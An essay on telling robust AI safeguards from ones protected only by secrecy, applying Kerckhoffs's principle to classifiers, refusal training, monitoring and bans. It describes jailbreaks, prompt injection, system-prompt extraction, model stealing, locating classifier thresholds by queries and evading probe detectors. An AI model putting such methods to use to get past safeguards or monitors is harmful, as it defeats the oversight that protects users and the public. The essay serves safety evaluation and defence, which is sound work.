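# Telling robust AI safeguards from safeguards protected only by secrecy

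## What it means for a safeguard to depend on secrecy

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, filter what users type and what the models answer, and ban customers who break the rules. They also ask people to attack these measures, and use the results as part of their public case that a powerful model is safe to release.

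Suppose testers spend a month attacking a filter that should block questions about making weapons, and the filter blocks every attack. This result could mean that the filter is strong enough to stop even someone who has read its code, training data and settings. It could also mean that the testers failed because they did not know how the filter works, in which case the protection may last only until somebody finds out.

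In June 2026 the US government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had got past the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new filter, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the filter works against that technique, but it doesn't show how the filter would fare against someone who knew what Anthropic had changed and looked for a way around it.

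### The rule in cryptography

Cryptographers faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second and most famous is that the system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the translation reprinted in Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. Kerckhoffs was referring to the material part of the system, its tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices, and not to the key, the small piece of information that two correspondents share and that determines how a particular message is scrambled.

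The modern form of the principle, given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Claude Shannon, whose *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gave the subject a mathematical theory, put it as "the enemy knows the system". The rule then spread from ciphers to computers in general. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), listed "open design" among eight principles for building protection mechanisms. They wrote that mechanisms should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on the ignorance of potential attackers (reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*).

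A secret key is acceptable when a secret mechanism is not, partly because of how many people have to hold the secret. Kerckhoffs observed that an army can give a system that needs secrecy to hardly anyone but its commanders-in-chief. If more officers have it, the enemy may capture it in any engagement that one of them fights, even without a traitor. A key is also easier to replace. An army that loses one can change it, but an army that loses its secret machine or codebook has to invent another and get it to everybody who used the old one. With a public cipher, a designer can also count the possible keys and estimate how long a search through them would take, while nobody can put a comparable number on the chance that an enemy will work out how a hidden machine operates.

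Saltzer and Schroeder added that separating the mechanism from the key lets many people inspect the mechanism without weakening it, and lets sceptical users check that it is good enough for their purposes. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. This applies less to a hosted AI model than to the software of 1975, since the filter stays on the company's servers and users get only its decisions.

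None of this requires anyone to publish a design. Petitcolas notes, on a web page that hosts the 1883 article, that the designer need only assume the method is public while creating it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a wiki article with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, quotes the security researcher Steven Bellovin as saying that once the design assumes an informed enemy, there is nothing wrong with trying to keep it secret as a further hurdle. His example is Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. One obstacle for the British was that they did not know how its keyboard connected to the rotors. A 1975 footnote by Saltzer and Schroeder records that people used to military security often wanted the design kept secret as well, because secrecy could make breaking in harder and, especially, increase the risk of detection.

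So a mechanism can be secret without depending on secrecy. Dependence is about what would happen if the secret came out.

### The layers around a current model

For an AI model, "the mechanism" includes several layers of safeguards. The innermost is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. The next layer consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the conversation as it happens. An input classifier checks what the user sends, an output classifier checks what the model produces, and either can stop the exchange. In Fable 5, a request that triggers the new cybersecurity classifier goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

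Where a classifier draws the line between requests it allows and requests it blocks matters to an attacker. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that slips just past the line reaches only fairly innocent material. It calls this a "safety margin", and for Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch, which meant refusing more legitimate work. The line can also move after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes updates that made the biology classifier trigger on many fewer benign requests.

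Offline monitoring searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse. It cannot take back an answer, but it can lead to an account ban, which makes repeated probing harder. Access controls decide who gets which version of the system. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two products have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The general public gets Fable 5.1, while vetted people and organisations can get Mythos 5.1, which has some of the safeguards relaxed.

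The table shows how knowledge of these layers usually divides when a developer keeps its weights private. Practice differs between companies.

| Layer | What outsiders usually know | What usually stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The usage policy; what a refusal looks like | The training examples, the details of the method, the weights |
| Input and output classifiers | That they exist; the broad topics they cover | Their weights and training data, the score each request receives, the threshold for a block |
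| Offline monitoring | That it exists | Which patterns raise an alert, how much traffic it covers, how soon a person looks |
| Access controls | Who may apply, and for what | How the company verifies applicants and spots a borrowed account |
| Account bans | The terms of service | How many violations lead to a ban; the signals that tie a new account to a banned one |

Companies can choose to move a fact from the right-hand column to the middle one. In a follow-up post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists in some detail which activities its classifiers should block and which they should allow. It also mentions that it publishes its models' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. An attacker who reads the post knows quite well what the classifiers are meant to block, but still doesn't know their weights.

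A company can also hide whether a safeguard has acted on a particular request. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* points out that Fable 5's cyber and biology filters notify users when they trigger. The model's original documentation described another safeguard, aimed at people using Fable 5 to build competing frontier models, that would give no sign. According to the passage quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), this safeguard would make the model less useful on such requests, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly. A changelog entry from two days after release, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, records that the safeguard now switches to an Opus model instead. In the original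 version, Anthropic had published the general design and hidden only the individual decisions. Hiding those decisions still matters because trial and error is slow for an attacker who can't tell whether an attempt worked.

### Attacks and access

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Some jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each organisation that uses the term sets its own threshold for "most". Prompt injection instead targets the model's user. An attacker plants text in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user's wishes.

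Either kind of attack can be static or adaptive. A static attack comes from a fixed list, and the tester runs it unchanged against any safeguard. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to defeat a particular safeguard. The 99% figure for Fable 5 concerns one known technique, so the attack is close to static.

Testers also differ in what they can see. With black-box access they see only inputs and outputs, as an ordinary customer does. With white-box access they see everything, including the weights. Grey-box access is anything in between, where a tester might have the classifier's score for each request, or a written description of the layers, but no copy of the system. A tester's level of access doesn't determine how much they adapt their attacks. A black-box attacker can keep rewording a request according to what gets through, while a tester with the full weights might only run last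 year's list of jailbreaks.

### A definition

Let A(K, B) be the highest attack success rate that anyone could achieve against a given safeguard with knowledge K and budget B. The success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the attack works, and an evaluation has to use the same definition throughout. The budget covers time, money, computation, queries and skill. K ranges from "none", meaning only what the public could look up, to "full", meaning the entire mechanism, including weights. K excludes keys, because otherwise every cipher would count as dependent on secrecy.

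A safeguard is robust at budget B if A(K, B) is low even when K is full. It depends on secrecy if A(K, B) is low only when K is small. The knowledge gap measures the difference:

**Knowledge gap at budget B = A(full, B) − A(none, B)**

The gap cannot be negative, because an attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge. The best achievable result therefore never gets worse as K grows, and by the same reasoning it never gets worse as B grows.

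Three invented filters, all facing the same budget, show why a reader needs both success rates as well as the gap:

| Filter | A(none, B) | A(full, B) | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Curtain | 2% | 70% | 68 points |
| Paper | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

A black-box test could not distinguish Granite from Curtain. Paper also has a small gap, but only because it is weak against every attacker, so a small gap alone is not evidence that a safeguard is strong.

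Both properties come in degrees. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. If that is right, no product on the market would meet a requirement that A = 0 at every budget. It is more useful to ask how large B must be before A(full, B) exceeds a tolerable level, which depends on the harm. A 4% success rate might be acceptable for insults but terrible for nerve agents. Dependence on secrecy also varies by degree, because K can be partial. An attacker might gain nothing from learning that an output classifier exists, but gain a lot from then learning its threshold.

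A larger budget can also let an attacker learn about the safeguard. Someone with enough queries may work out roughly where a classifier's decision boundary lies by watching what it blocks. A(none, B) then rises towards A(full, B) without any leak, so a gap measured at a hundred queries may be quite different at a million. Hidden decisions, bans and monitoring all make this learning harder.

K covers facts about the safeguard, not possession of a working jailbreak. An attacker can copy a public jailbreak without knowing anything about the classifier it defeats. The draft severity scale in Anthropic's follow-up post scores possession of a technique separately, under "discoverability". A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

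The main practical difficulty is that A can't be observed directly, because it is the best that any attacker could do and a test shows only what particular attackers did. Apart from sampling error, every measured success rate is a lower bound on A, so a single rate can make the safeguard look stronger than it is, but not weaker. The gap is the difference between two lower bounds, so its measured value can be too small or too large. Suppose the informed team attacking Curtain reaches 10% where 70% was possible, while the uninformed team reaches its full 2%. The measured gap is then 8 percentage points, but the true gap is 68. If instead the informed team does its best and the uninformed team falls short, the measured gap is too large. Measuring the gap well therefore takes two teams of matched skill and budget. This is hard to arrange because a team with its own copy of the weights can try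 attacks all day without using up queries or risking a ban.

### Three things that are not secrecy of mechanism

A login system that stops working when a password leaks isn't badly designed for that reason, because the password is a small secret that its owner can easily replace. Gantmann and Akhawe think that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget his third requirement, that correspondents must be able to change the key at will. But Kerckhoffs rejected the argument, made by some of his contemporaries, that a breakable cipher was good enough for an army that could change keys whenever it liked. He called this a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign, and pointed out that an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. A changeable key limits the damage from a leak, but it doesn't protect a mechanism that an enemy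 can break without the key. It is far from obvious what could serve as a key in a safeguard made of neural networks.

Most modern ciphers can be broken in principle, but the calculation would take far longer than any attacker has, even one who knows the algorithm perfectly. In the notation above, A(full, B) stays near zero for every realistic budget and rises only for unrealistically large ones. This is robustness, and Kerckhoffs's first requirement allowed for it by asking that a system be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. It is easily confused with secrecy because either can explain why attackers have not yet succeeded. Anthropic's statement that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce" is about B. Readers also need to know about K, meaning whether jailbreaks would stay that hard to produce for someone who had read the classifier's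 training data.

Evaluators often keep their test questions private, including lists of attack prompts, to prevent overfitting, where a system does well on the exact items it trained on and badly on anything slightly different. If a private list of jailbreaks leaks and a developer trains on it, the score becomes worthless but the safeguard is no weaker, and evaluators can fix the problem by writing new questions. Keeping the test private also does little to show whether a safeguard depends on secrecy. If the people who write the attacks know nothing about the mechanism, even an unseen list still measures success at K = none, and Curtain would pass it as easily as Granite.

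## The view that testers should assume attackers know the mechanism

Curtain, the invented filter with a 68-point knowledge gap, would pass a test by people who knew nothing about it but fail one by people who had read its design. Many security researchers conclude from cases like this that evaluators should assume attackers know the whole mechanism and should give their testers the same knowledge.

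Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out this view in detail for machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, building on a principle that was already widely held in security research. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often only slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. Researchers kept publishing defences that others soon broke, and Carlini and colleagues put much of this down to poor testing. They ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their guiding principle is that the attacker understands the defence completely. They apply it even where attackers have only black-box access, because they don't think a designer can reasonably count on the algorithm staying secret.

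In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to outside audits of commercial AI systems, which at the time were all black-box as far as the public knew. They think auditors find more problems with white-box access, even when customers will only ever see inputs and outputs. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. They also object that black-box access prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately, such as an input filter and the model behind it.

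The view rests on three arguments, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Secrets leak

In early August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a database of known child sexual abuse images. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a short string of bits that should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. On 18 August somebody posted what they said was the code of Apple's hash function, NeuralHash. Within hours somebody else claimed to have two different images with the same hash, according to press reports collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). Bruce Schneier's post *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) adds that the function was already in iOS 14.3, which Apple had released the previous December. NeuralHash had therefore gone unnoticed on phones for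 about eight months, until Apple's announcement gave people a reason to look for it and its purported code appeared about two weeks later. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) then showed that minor changes to an image could force a collision, and that other changes could alter the hash to prevent a match.

NeuralHash is an imperfect example of failed secrecy, though, because Apple never planned to keep it secret. Apple said in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021) that the function and its threshold, initially 30 matching images, would ship inside the operating system, where researchers could inspect the code. Apple did keep private the details of a second, independent hash on its servers, meant to catch images altered to collide. The collisions of August 2021 did not affect that second hash.

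Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009 and serves the same purpose for over 150 organisations, is closer to a true secret because Microsoft has never published the algorithm. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel still attacked it in their 2026 paper, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, using leaked code that lets anyone run PhotoDNA without understanding it. They found pairs of different images with nearly the same hash after roughly 25,000 to 131,000 evaluations (2^14.6 to 2^17).

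They also ran NeuralHash, taken from an iPhone, on unaltered photographs of faces. A good 96-bit hash should need about 2^48 evaluations before two inputs collide by chance. NeuralHash produced several collisions after about 2^16, about four billion times fewer. Apple reproduced the results. The attack required a working copy of the function but no knowledge of its design, so keeping the design secret would not have prevented it.

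These functions leaked partly because attackers had copies on their own devices. A hosted AI model stays on the company's servers, so the relevant question is what leaks through the interface.

System prompts leak easily. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) recovered most hidden prompts from every model it reports on in detail, with approximate recovery rates from 67.9% to 94.5% across seven open-weight models. In 2026 Zheng, Wu and colleagues, in *Just Ask*, used an automated agent to extract prompts from 41 commercial models, with ordinary access and 20 attempts per model, and reported success on all 41. That result is less certain because they had no true prompt to compare with for most of the models, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers. A model might produce the same false answer each time, or have no hidden prompt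 to reveal, and more than a quarter of the models misidentified their developer. In one case that they could check, a component of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the extracted text scored 0.94 for similarity with text that others had recovered from the software itself.

One leaked prompt gives an idea of how long such secrets last. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) studied 407 leaked, reconstructed or officially published prompts from 62 vendors in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, gathering them between 17 June and 11 July 2026. The collection includes a leaked prompt for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. If the leaked prompt is genuine, its unpublished part stayed secret for at most 32 days. The leaked file has 17,501 words, compared with 2,677 in the version Anthropic published, and contains 88% of the published version's five-word sequences. This overlap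 is some evidence that the file is real, although a forger could have pasted in the published text.

An attacker who reads these leaked prompts mostly learns about tools. In the five Claude prompts for which Patsakis and colleagues had both versions, safety policy made up about 9% of the leaked text on average, and instructions for using tools made up 57%. A leaked prompt can still help an attacker, who can see which exceptions a rule allows and claim one, but it doesn't contain any of a classifier's weights or training data.

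Interfaces have also leaked parts of models. The last step in a language model multiplies a vector **g** of *h* internal numbers by a matrix **W**:

**z = Wg**

The result **z** is a list of *l* scores, one for each word or word-piece that could come next. Since *h* is much smaller than *l*, every list the model can produce lies in an *h*-dimensional slice of an *l*-dimensional space. An attacker who collects enough lists can find *h* by counting the independent directions among them, and then work out **W** up to a change of coordinates.

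In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the final projection matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. They found that the hidden dimension was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's full matrix would cost under $2,000. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that leaves only a rotation or reflection undetermined. It also reports that outputs can reveal the size of a bottleneck one layer further in.

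This is still a small part of a model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, notes that the 2024 attack exploited log-probabilities, a type of score that the interface returned. A safety classifier that returns only "allowed" or "blocked" reveals far less per query. None of the cases above involves the weights or training data of a hosted safeguard classifier. They are strong evidence against relying on the secrecy of anything that ships to users or sits in the prompt, but weaker evidence against relying on the secrecy of components that stay on a server.

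### Knowledge in place of time

A company might give testers a few weeks before launch, but attackers are far more numerous and have as long as the product is on sale. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends whatever time the best attack requires. No test can last that long, but an evaluator can give testers information so that they find in weeks what might take outsiders years.

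An attacker who has an image classifier's weights can compute how its score would change with each pixel, called the gradient, in a single backward pass through the network. Without the weights, the simplest substitute is to change each number in the image separately and watch the score. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so this method needs at least that many queries for each step of the attack. Better methods need fewer, but Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones.

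Knowing the mechanism also saves testers time. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that analysed a set of defences from a 2018 conference and spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. With working copies, the team could have spent most of that time on attacks.

Having the weights seems to save attackers less time with language models than with image models. Text is made of separate words, so an attacker can't nudge a prompt slightly along the gradient as they would a pixel. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that prompts written with human guidance are among the most effective. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, also concede that white-box attacks on these models are weak. A team writing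 jailbreaks by hand might find a description of the classifier's training data more useful than the weights.

There is also no known way to convert attackers' knowledge into an equivalent amount of time. A company that uses A(full, two weeks) to estimate A(none, three years) could therefore be wrong in either direction. The informed testers might use a fact that no amount of querying would reveal, which would make the safeguard look too weak. Or a few testers with the full design might miss something that thousands of strangers would stumble on, which would make it look too strong. Experiments with informed attackers can measure how much knowledge helps against a particular safeguard, but not how many years of uninformed attacks it is equivalent to.

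### A claim that covers every attacker

The remaining argument would hold even if nothing ever leaked. Calling a safeguard secure makes a claim about attacks that nobody has tried yet. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. Their example is a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately.

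A result about fully informed attackers also covers everybody who knows less. If A(full, B) is low, the safeguard holds against a former employee, a competitor with a stolen document and a teenager using the chat interface, provided none of them exceeds the budget. A result about uninformed attackers stops applying as soon as one of them learns something about the mechanism, even though the safeguard itself hasn't changed. A claim of safety against uninformed attackers is also hard to refute, because the developer can respond to any successful attack by saying that the attacker knew too much to count.

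For these reasons, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. Carlini and a co-author had once used such attackers in a paper, but only to show that some defences failed even against them. They later regretted not making this purpose clear and asked people to stop citing the paper to justify studying unaware attackers.

An attacker who knows the mechanism can still be limited in other ways. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack has to stay within the capabilities the defence claims to resist, and that attacks beyond them are useful research but don't break the defence. They are less willing to credit a defence for making attackers work a bit harder. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likewise points out that a defence isn't more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. This is fair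 for a difference of seconds, but a safeguard that increases the effort a jailbreak takes from an hour to three months of expert work has achieved something, and a claim about its robustness can specify how much attacker effort it covers.

Schwinn and colleagues extend the argument from single claims to the whole field. They write that over the past decade researchers neglected rigorous, standard evaluation and produced ad hoc defences that seemed effective until later tests showed that most were not. They partly blame reliance on security through obscurity, and say it is unclear whether proprietary language models have become more robust or just harder to study. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the field's problems are now less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the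 old ones about images.

The 2019 paper leaves room for an objection to this view. Carlini and colleagues accept that protecting a particular spam detector from people with no direct access to its model requires a very different evaluation from finding the worst case for a self-driving car. AI companies could argue that their safeguards are like the spam detector.

### What would the key be?

The hardest objection is that the comparison with ciphers may not hold. A cipher's security depends entirely on a secret key, but if a tester gets everything inside a neural safeguard, it is unclear what secret the defender has left.

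Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, provided that the secret is easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker cannot learn anything about it by querying the system. The obvious candidates are weights, thresholds, random seeds and hidden prompts.

**Weights.** *Obfuscated Gradients* would have testers assume that every attacker knows at least the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries, which leaves room for secret weights. A company can replace a classifier's weights by retraining it, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's cyber filter, and this costs far less than retraining a frontier model. But it is much more work than changing a password, and it may not undo the damage if the old weights leak. Attacks often transfer between models, even ones with different architectures and training data, and Casper and colleagues report that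 attacks built on open-source models worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. So an attack developed on the old weights may well work on the new ones, whereas an old cipher key can't decrypt messages encrypted with a new key. Queries can also expose a layer of the model, as with ada and babbage, or let an attacker train a cheaper imitation on the model's outputs.

A threshold meets the first condition, because a company can change it in seconds, but it fails the second, because an attacker can find it quickly. Suppose an attacker has the classifier's weights but doesn't know the score, from 0 to 1, at which it starts to block. If they can write inputs with any score they like and see which ones get through, each query can halve the range. Seven queries narrow it to 1/128, which locates the threshold to within a hundredth. The company also can't move the threshold very far, since a stricter setting blocks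 more legitimate users and a looser one lets more harm through.

**Random seeds.** If a defence adds the same secret numbers to every output, an attacker can recover them by subtracting the output they expected from the one they got. Carlini and colleagues use almost exactly this example of a bad secret. Fresh randomness for each request is a good one: there is nothing lasting to steal, and the defender can let everyone know the distribution. However, it protects a single attempt much better than a series. If an attack gets past a randomised filter with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

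**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of guessing a modern cipher key is so small that repetition doesn't help, but 5% is an ordinary success rate for a jailbreak. Randomness therefore adds little protection unless something, such as account bans, limits the number of attempts.

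**Hidden prompts** take the least work to replace, and vendors already rewrite thousands of words between versions. They are also the easiest to extract. In controlled tests on four models, Zheng and colleagues found that an instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of extraction by only 6.0%, and a prompt that described common extraction attacks reduced it by 18.4%. *From Models to Services* attributes the instruction's weakness to its being part of the same text that the attacker is trying to manipulate. Yet in a subset of the leaked collection, most vendors whose prompts contained any such protection relied only on an instruction not to disclose the prompt.

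The system does use ordinary keys to control access. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, so vetted users are presumably distinguished from everyone else by an account credential, which the company can revoke and reissue. Inside the safeguard, only fresh randomness meets both conditions.

This objection weakens the analogy with cryptography more than people who use the analogy tend to admit. Kerckhoffs's rule was practical because designers could satisfy it, but nobody has shown a comparable design for a neural classifier. If every alternative also gets weaker when an attacker has its weights, it is unreasonable to call a safeguard badly engineered for that reason. A(full, B) is still a valid measurement, though. A safeguard with no key protects against an informed attacker only by being hard to beat, and a buyer or regulator needs to know how hard it is. Weights are neither clearly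 key nor clearly mechanism, so an evaluator can reasonably report results both with and without attacker access to them.

### Testing with full knowledge doesn't require publication

Companies often worry that giving testers the mechanism amounts to giving it to attackers. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to keep it confidential. A developer can build an interface that lets auditors run any white-box analysis but not copy the weights. It can give them complete access to mock versions of the model and data, let them write their tests there, and then run those tests on the real system. Or it can bring auditors to a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. Developers can combine any of these with confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which have long been standard in financial auditing.

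Casper and colleagues warn that some outputs from these interfaces, such as the product of a layer's weights and the activations entering it, could let somebody reconstruct the weights. They regard designing a flexible, secure interface as an open research problem. Auditors also increase the number of people who know the secret, which was Kerckhoffs's worry about officers. But a developer's own staff already know it, and competitors try to hire them.

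A copy tested in a secure room can also behave differently from the product that customers use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because repeated queries show faithfully how a system behaves in practice. It leaves open when auditors need more access. A company can let testers use both the copy and the product, and should if it wants to know whether account bans and monitoring stop an attack that worked on the copy.

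Carlini and colleagues separately urge researchers to release their code and trained models, mainly so that others can check the evaluation. A company can decline that advice and set aside the wider case for public disclosure, but still let a dozen testers under contract read everything.

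## The view that secrecy is a legitimate layer and tests should match real attackers

A second view treats secrecy as a legitimate layer of protection as long as it isn't the only one. On this view, a test should give attackers roughly the knowledge and budget that real attackers have. Suppose a dozen testers read everything about a filter and beat it in an afternoon. If nobody outside the company could repeat their attack, the result is a poor guide to how much harm the filter prevents.

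The hypothetical filters Curtain and Paper show what can go wrong when tests don't match real attackers. Attackers who know how the filters work beat Curtain 70% of the time and Paper 65%, so a test that gives attackers full knowledge ranks Paper slightly higher. A company that followed this ranking would choose Paper, which stops 40% of uninformed attempts, over Curtain, which stops 98%.

Let *f* be the share of attempts that come from people who know the mechanism. Curtain then lets through (2 + 68*f*)% of attempts and Paper lets through (60 + 5*f*)%, so Curtain blocks more unless *f* is above about 92%. At launch *f* is presumably tiny, but it could jump to nearly 100% in a day if somebody posts the design. The choice depends on how likely that is, how fast the company could replace the filter, and what harm the filter is meant to prevent. An average over all attempts is a sensible measure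 for spam, but one informed attacker trying to build a weapon may matter more than thousands of uninformed ones.

### How secrecy and bans work together

An attacker who doesn't know how a safeguard works has to learn by probing it, and a company can watch for probes. Suppose an attacker needs 70 probes to find a way past a filter, and each carries an independent 3% risk of a ban. The chance of finishing on one account is 0.97^70, or about 12%. An attacker who has read the design might need only 5 probes and would finish about 86% of the time, so bans would rarely stop anyone if the design were public. If the company kept the design secret but didn't ban anyone, the attacker would need 65 more queries, which might take a few minutes. Using both would stop about 88% of attackers limited to one account, but an attacker who can open new accounts and keep what they have learned would lose only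 about two accounts on average.

Security engineers stack imperfect layers so that an attacker has to get past all of them, an approach they call defence in depth. It works best when the layers fail separately. Secrecy is a slightly awkward layer because one leaked document could describe the classifiers, the monitoring and the rules for bans.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue for judging whole systems in this way. They claim that researchers have held back the development of defences by giving attackers too much freedom and defenders too little. Their subject is attacks that use adversarial examples, also called evasion attacks. All 31 evasion defences in one open-source IBM library either filter out adversarial inputs or make the model handle them better. Eykholt and colleagues contrast this with a login page, which locks an account after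 several wrong passwords. *Obfuscated Gradients*, however, had called it meaningless to limit an attacker artificially to fewer than several thousand iterations.

Eykholt and colleagues tested how visible the probing is by running two attacks, 100 times each, on a small image classifier that had gone through defensive training. With no monitoring, both attacks always succeeded. The black-box attack, which used only the model's outputs, needed about 72 queries on average. They then added a detector that looks for runs of very similar queries. With the detector in place, the black-box attack succeeded without detection in 13 of 100 trials, and an attack with full access to the model succeeded in 7. The detector raised no false alarms on 117,577 photographs of landmarks or on two smaller sets of ordinary inputs.

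An attacker who expected the detector could still beat it almost every time by sending extra queries, but first had to guess one of its hidden settings. Guessing too low led to detection, but guessing too high only meant sending more queries, so a patient attacker could guess high. In this case secrecy slowed the attack, which Eykholt and colleagues consider worthwhile because it gives the defender time to respond.

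Most of this evidence, though, is about the attacker's budget, not the attacker's knowledge. Carlini and colleagues already let defenders specify which attacker capabilities they claim to resist. An evaluator could explain the whole mechanism to testers and still ban their accounts when they set off an alarm. Eykholt and colleagues don't argue for secret designs, and they think defenders should probably always assume that attackers suspect some form of detection.

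Eykholt and colleagues show that researchers often assume an attacker has knowledge without having to obtain it. One example is a 2023 paper about a model that looks for improper access to hospital records. Even the attacker with only partial knowledge knew 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 entries. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who worked all seven days would see about 140. But a realistic attacker sometimes has inside information, and two of the four security incidents and exercises they describe began with leaks. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, exposed source code and credentials through a misconfigured server, and the email security company Proofpoint put its model's outputs in the headers of the emails it scanned.

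Eykholt and colleagues think the stricter standard has led reviewers to reject useful defences, and point to two papers turned down by a 2020 machine-learning conference. A reviewer of one paper thought that the defence just made attacks harder to design. Eykholt and colleagues also counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only 4 on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. But they explicitly make no judgement about whether the rejected defences worked, and we would also expect a lopsided count if most defences were bad. The examples are good evidence that reviewers are suspicious of defences, but only weak evidence that they rejected useful ones.

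A test of language models can match likely attackers by using publicly documented jailbreaks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, collected more than 60 such techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol using the same search, and it reports the cost for those models as above $14,200.

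These numbers are useful to anyone worried about attackers who copy what is already public. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems right. The search could not distinguish a model like Granite from one like Curtain. The $14,200 is the cost of recombining known techniques, so it may not apply to an attacker who invents a new one.

### Attackers who have to think of the attack

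In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) disputes Kerckhoffs's principle. He points out that Shannon imagined an attacker with unlimited computing power, and that Diffie and Hellman later assumed a more realistic limit, which led to modern cryptography. Yet cryptographers still assume that the attacker will find any practical attack that exists. Pavlovic calls this attacker an "omnipotent programmer" and asks why nobody has also limited the attacker's ability to find attacks.

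Pavlovic uses game theory to describe security. In a game of imperfect information, such as an idealised card game, the players know each other's preferences and habits, and only the cards are hidden. In a game of incomplete information, the preferences and habits are hidden too. Kerckhoffs's principle treats security as the first kind of game, in which the attacker knows how the lock works but doesn't have the key. Pavlovic thinks security is the second kind, and that a defender can improve the odds by hiding how the lock works and by studying the attacker.

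His everyday example is a child-proof lock, which usually has no key and works only because a toddler can't figure it out. His other example is the DVD. Every disc had to carry its own decryption key, so the copy protection depended on people not knowing where to look. Most people didn't know until programmers reverse engineered the system, and the industry then responded with new features and lawsuits.

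I would not put much weight on the lock, since toddlers don't post instructions for each other.

 A jailbreak is closer to the DVD, because others can copy it once a single person has worked it out.

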